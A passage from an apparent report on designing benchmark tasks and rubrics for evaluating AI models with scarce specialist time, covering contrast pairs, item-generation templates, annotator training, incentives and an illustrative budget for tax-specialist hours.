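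Task creators can test whether a rubric covers a detail, such as a deadline, by scoring an answer with and without the sentence that states it. This works better than comparing two unrelated answers, which differ in so many ways that a rubric that omits the deadline might still rank them correctly by luck. When the deadline is the only difference, the rubric can separate the two versions only if it covers the deadline. A model grader should score each version several times, because random variation can also give them different scores.

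The test should use the same result that the evaluation will report. Under Surge AI's 95% rule, the two answers can get different scores on a long rubric and still both pass, so an evaluator who reports pass rates would have to give the deadline more weight.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, a paper on language testing, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small changes to existing test questions so that the right answer changed. For example, replacing "worn" with "banned" in a claim about school uniforms reverses which side an argument supports. A model counts as consistent only if it gets every version right, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time on a pair of yes-or-no questions, compared with 50% on a single question. Models did up to 25% worse on the altered questions than on the originals.

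Gardner and colleagues estimate that one person can produce roughly 1,000 altered questions in about a week, or one every two and a half minutes. Editing a tax client's records would take much longer. The researchers advise a dataset's designers to make the changes themselves, because the distinctions it is meant to test are hard to explain to crowd workers. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while making the changes, since this can tie the test to one model's quirks. A specialist could first write pairs from experience, then add others after reading models' answers.

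Several projects have used pairs to check rubrics, as Shah and colleagues did with clinicians' best and worst notes. In research on training, *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model write rubrics from pairs of answers and keeps only those that reproduce people's preferences. *CDRRM* (2026) instructs a model to check whether its new rubric predicts the known winner, the loser or a tie. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) has a model turn a good answer into one that looks plausible but is worse in an important way. A specialist could use that method to get several weak answers quickly and keep those whose faults matter.

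These projects test parts of the method, but having specialists supply the pairs while less experienced creators write the tasks is still a proposal, and its effect on quality is unknown. Gardner and colleagues say their own sets can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. The same limit applies here, because a specialist who forgets about the deadline won't write a pair that tests for it.

### Templates with limits

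Exam writers can produce hundreds of questions from one template using a method called automatic item generation. An expert first sets out how to solve a type of problem, for example by listing which symptoms point to which diagnosis. The expert then marks the parts of a question that can change and lists the allowed values for each. A program combines these values, leaving out any combinations the expert has excluded.

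A home-sale template might let the program change the date Anna moved out. Her deadline moves with it, always three years later:

| Anna moved out at the end of | Sale in mid-October 2026 | Sale in mid-January 2027 | What the task mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Too late | Too late | Telling her she has already missed the deadline |
| December 2023 | Qualifies | Too late | Choosing between the two dates |
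| August 2024 | Qualifies | Qualifies | Warning her about a deadline she hasn't mentioned |
| August 2026 | Qualifies | Qualifies | Applying the rule |

In the last row the deadline is almost three years away, so omitting it doesn't make an answer much worse. A creator who treated the date as arbitrary could generate hundreds of tasks like this that miss the point of the original. The specialist has to set the range of dates, and may need a different rubric for each row.

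In *A suggestive approach for assessing item quality, usability and validity* (2023), Falcão, Pereira and colleagues tested templates for generating questions with 20 people at a Portuguese medical school, including students, administrative staff and clinicians. Each person wrote one surgery question by hand, attended a short workshop and then designed a template on another topic. Designing a template took 74 minutes on average, compared with 31 minutes for writing a question by hand, so a template saved time from the third question onwards. People without clinical training took about as long as clinicians and generated more questions.

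The template questions also scored higher for quality, averaging 4.92 out of 5 against 2.93 for the handwritten ones. But these scores come from one reviewer, who rated only 27 questions. The scale rewarded questions that described a patient, required reasoning and had no technical flaws, features a template can largely guarantee. Everyone wrote their handwritten question before the workshop, so the training may have helped as much as the template. In a separate exam taken by 132 students, 13 template questions and 15 handwritten ones were about equally difficult.

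Hundreds of questions from one template provide much less information than hundreds of independent ones. Suppose results on two questions from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated tasks given earlier, 300 questions from one template are worth about two independent questions, and 30 from each of ten templates are worth about 19.

Small changes to a question can also affect its difficulty more than experts expect. Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Item Generation*, made four supposedly equivalent versions of each of 50 exam questions and gave them to 2,218 final-year students at 12 British medical schools. After they removed four faulty questions, the share of correct answers differed by at least 15 percentage points between versions for 21 of the remaining 46. On a question about kidney stones, the share ranged from 30% to 60%, apparently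 because only some versions used the textbook description of where the pain spreads. Experts' estimates of how borderline students would do on these versions ranged from 52% to 60%.

Each school took only one set of versions, so differences between schools may explain part of this. A clearer warning comes from one of the faulty questions, for which the program produced versions with more than one correct answer. The students' results didn't reveal the problem. The researchers had reviewed the versions before the exam but found it only when they read each one afterward.

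AI models can now draft the templates. *Using a Hybrid of AI and Template-Based Method in Automatic Item Generation* (Kıyak and Kononowicz, 2025) describes a method in which an expert gives ChatGPT an existing question and chooses which parts can change. ChatGPT proposes values for those parts and links each value to a diagnosis, and the expert corrects the output. Two templates took less than ten minutes each, but nobody tested the resulting questions on students.

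Specialists need to check how a template's values combine, as well as each value on its own. The published drafts, which the researchers deliberately left uncorrected, include a template about a girl with an allergic reaction. One value has her fall ill after exposure to cold wind, and another gives her symptoms after eating specific foods. Both point to anaphylaxis, so the program could combine them into a confusing case with two competing triggers.

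### Training and feedback

Specialists can also teach other people to write better tasks. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* by randomly assigning Mechanical Turk workers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. One group only wrote questions, and another also had to explain what made each one difficult. The other two groups took a tutorial and then did three practice rounds with feedback, after which only the better writers continued. In one of these groups, three experts judged the questions throughout. In the other, experts judged the first practice round and promoted the best 20% of workers to judge the rest.

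The table shows how far two models' accuracy fell below human accuracy on questions where all the human answers agreed. A larger gap means the questions were harder for models but still clear to people.

| Method | Cost per question | Gap for RoBERTa, in points | Gap for UnifiedQA, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $1.75 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Writing with explanations | $2.00 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
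| Training, mostly judged by other workers | $5.00 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Training, judged by experts | $4.23 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Feedback from experts worked best. It also cost less than feedback from workers, even with the experts' time included, because five workers had to judge each question. The workers agreed with each other much less than the experts did (0.33 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). Asking for explanations didn't help. Nearly half of a sample of explanations were copies or near-copies, such as a remark that the question required deep knowledge.

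The cost of training per question falls as the same workers write more. Training added about $3,900 to the cost of 1,580 questions, which the trained workers wrote for $1.75 each. If they had written 10,000, the average cost including training would have been about $2.14 per question.

The result is limited by its use of RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, which are very old models. The experts' group produced fewer questions on which everyone agreed (58%, against 71% for writing only) and more generic ones, such as asking for the main point of the passage (about 15%, against 3%). The experiment also combined training with selection. Only a fifth of the workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round, so it may have found good writers more than it trained them. Either is useful to an evaluator recruiting on Mechanical Turk, but one recruiting tax specialists probably can't drop four out of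 five of them.

Experts spent about 30 minutes per worker on the judging. These experts were mostly the researchers, so they knew what the questions were for. Feedback from someone who knows the subject but not the evaluation may be less useful.

Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, followed two groups at IBM for about a year. Both wrote conversations in which a chatbot has to answer from a collection of documents, and corrected the chatbot's answers. Seven in-house writers could message the researchers and meet them on video calls. Forty external writers received instructions and feedback through a representative of their company. The groups' pilot conversations were similar, but they diverged after the researchers asked for harder ones:

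| Average per conversation | In-house, pilot | In-house, main work | External, pilot | External, main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 3.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Answers the writer had to correct | 1.5 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 |

Reviewers accepted 87% of the in-house conversations and 69% of the external ones. The external company had already rejected 309 of 800 conversations, so only about 42% of the 800 passed both checks.

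Direct contact probably helped, but the two groups also differed in pay and experience. In-house writers earned an hourly wage, while external writers earned a fixed amount per accepted conversation and had no financial reason to make it longer. Most in-house writers had at least five years' experience of this kind of work, while most of the external writers who answered a survey had less than three. Practice alone wasn't enough, since three of the ten external writers who had made more than 100 conversations still described the steps in the wrong order.

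Rosenthal and colleagues recommend having external writers create conversations and in-house writers review them. In-house writers took 60 to 75 minutes to create a conversation and 30 to 45 minutes to review one. At the midpoints of these ranges, an accepted conversation took about two hours of in-house time if in-house writers created it and 54 minutes if external writers did. But the external conversations were much shorter. In-house time per question and answer was about 16 minutes for in-house conversations and 13 minutes for external ones, so most of the saving disappears.

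Two of their other suggestions take little effort. The in-house writers reported confusing instructions early, and the researchers used those reports to improve the material for the external group. An evaluator could do the same by trying a specification on a few people nearby before sending it to a hundred others. The researchers also recommend asking writers for specific kinds of question. For example, "What time does the park close?" should make the chatbot ask which park. A creator could similarly write a version of Anna's question without the move-out date, to prompt the model to ask for it.

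Medical schools have mostly tried workshops and peer review. In 13 studies that Karthikeyan and colleagues reviewed, both usually improved exam questions, although a series of three workshops at one school had no significant effect. *Effectiveness of longitudinal faculty development programs on MCQs items writing skills* reports fewer flaws and better discrimination after repeated workshops. Written guidelines alone seem weaker, since about one in three questions in one exam had flaws even though guidelines were available. Many of the studies compared a school's questions before and after a change without a control group, and some relied on volunteers, who may have been unusually keen. None measured whether training increased the number of good questions teachers wrote.

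### Sharing the work with novices and models

A rubric can help an inexperienced person both score work and comment on it. Yuan, Luther and colleagues (2016), in *Almost an Expert*, collected comments on 15 students' designs for a weather display. Twelve of the reviewers had a design degree and professional experience, and the other 24 had less expertise. Some reviewers in each group had a list of design principles from the course instructors, while the rest had only a blank box. The students rated each comment without knowing who had written it.

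They found the experts' comments more helpful when there was no list, but with the list the novices' comments did about as well. The novices' comments also cost less, at roughly 38 cents each on the platform where nearly all the novices worked, compared with 87 cents on the platform where the researchers found most of the experts.

The students rated how helpful a comment seemed, not whether it improved the design. They preferred positive, specific comments, and the list encouraged both qualities. The novices' reasons were often shallow or barely related to the problem they had raised, whereas highly rated comments from experts more often explained why something was wrong. The study was also small, so it may have missed a real difference. For evaluation tasks, novices with a good checklist could probably find missing files, unclear prompts and rubric lines without a threshold. A specialist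 should still handle disputes about whether a criterion belongs in the rubric.

Researchers can also draft rubrics for specialists to validate. Ruan and colleagues did this for five of the 11 kinds of task in *ExpertLongBench* by expanding existing professional protocols, which already contain much specialist knowledge. Specialists helped to design the other six rubrics from the start.

Specialists spent over ten hours on the 26-item rubric for summarising legal cases. It serves 100 cases, so that is about six minutes per case. But one rubric can list only what the cases have in common. To compensate, Ruan and colleagues compare each answer with a summary that a person wrote for that case. Writing such a summary can take a skilled lawyer more than ten hours.

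Szymanski and colleagues propose giving specialists, lay people and models different stages of the work, based on the criteria each group wrote in their study. In their workflow, specialists write criteria from the prompt alone and, if the budget allows, return later to mark errors and omissions in models' answers. Lay people comment on clarity and layout during ordinary user testing, which adds little cost. Models also work from the prompt alone, writing basic checks that an answer covers everything in it.

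Criteria from models and specialists can conflict. In the same study, a model's criterion required answers to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian didn't want the term used. A rubric with both criteria would penalise every answer. The evaluator needs to decide in advance whose criteria take precedence, and on matters of substance that should usually be the specialist's. Szymanski and colleagues haven't tested the complete workflow, so we don't know how much time it would save.

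### Payment and promotion

Paying creators by difficulty alone may lead them to write confusing tasks, because writing flaws can also make a question harder. *The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students* (2005) examined four medical school exams in which 36% to 65% of the questions had writing flaws. The flawed questions were up to 15 percentage points harder than sound ones on the same material. Across the exams, 53% of students would have passed on the sound questions but only 47% on the flawed ones.

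An evaluator can make the bonus depend on clarity as well, as GPQA did. Suppose, using invented figures, that models fail a clear question 40% of the time and an ambiguous one 80% of the time. Suppose also that two specialists, working separately, each agree with the author's answer 90% of the time on the clear question and 40% of the time on the ambiguous one.

| When the author receives a $100 bonus | Expected bonus, clear question | Expected bonus, ambiguous question |
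|---|---|---|
| Models fail | $40 | $80 |
| Models fail and both specialists agree with the author | $32 | $13 |

Under the second rule, the author earns more by writing the clear question, but still isn't rewarded for including the August 2027 deadline. A bonus for passing a contrast test that the author hasn't seen would help encourage authors to include it.

For most tasks, it is simpler to pay a fixed price for each task type in the specification. Authors can still predict how hard a task will be, but their pay shouldn't depend on the prediction.

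Promoting good creators to reviewers saves specialists' time and gives people a reason to stay. OpenAI did this for GDPval, where the creators already had years of experience in their occupations. The promoted workers in the study by Nangia and colleagues had only shown that they could write good questions, and they were unreliable judges. An evaluator should test separately whether creators can review. When Nangia and colleagues had workers answer finished questions, one in ten was a question that experts had already answered. They paid bonuses for correct answers and removed workers who got fewer than half right. An evaluator could include the five-line home-sale task in a similar test for task reviewers and promote only people who notice what it lacks.

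### An illustrative plan for 100 specialist hours

Suppose an evaluator has 100 hours of tax specialists' time and wants tasks on ten kinds of case, such as home sales and partnerships. Ten less experienced creators will each write ten tasks. All figures in this plan are invented to show how the practices could fit together.

| Use of specialists' time | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications: failure modes, limits on variable parts, essential criteria | 10 kinds of case × 2.5 hours | 25 |
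| Exemplars: a finished example and contrast pairs for creators to work from | 10 kinds of case × 2 hours | 20 |
| Feedback on practice tasks | 10 creators × 2 rounds × 1 hour | 20 |
| Sampling checks and repairs | 20 tasks × 1 hour, plus 15 hours for repairs | 35 |
| **Total** | | **100** |

The creators submit 100 tasks. A contrast test and a trial by another creator remove 30, leaving 70, or seven of each kind. The specialists spend 100 hours in total, about 1.4 hours per accepted task. In the earlier cost example, the same 100 hours would produce about eight tasks if specialists wrote them, or 20 if they spent two hours reviewing every submission. At that example's rates, the creators would earn $40,000 and the specialists $15,000, which comes to about $790 per accepted task, excluding the cost of the trials.

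The drawback is that specialists read only 20 of the 70 tasks. They should check two tasks from each specification, because a mistake in the specification will probably affect all seven tasks based on it and so appear in both. Isolated mistakes are harder to catch. If eight tasks each have a different fault, the specialists will read only two or three of them on average. The sample can show roughly how common such faults are, but most of them will stay in the benchmark. An evaluator who needs to measure 99% reliability would have to check every task.

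The plan also depends on specifications being quick to write. If each took ten hours, as the legal rubric in *ExpertLongBench* did, and everything else stayed the same, there would be time for only four kinds of case and 28 tasks.

A second batch of 70 tasks from the same specifications would need only 55 specialist hours, as long as the tax rules and the models' abilities hadn't changed much. But if results on tasks of the same kind correlate at 0.2, the first 70 tasks are equivalent to about 32 independent ones, and all 140 to only about 39. Spending another 100 hours on ten new kinds of case instead would bring the total to about 64, so the evaluator should usually write new specifications before ordering more tasks from the old ones.
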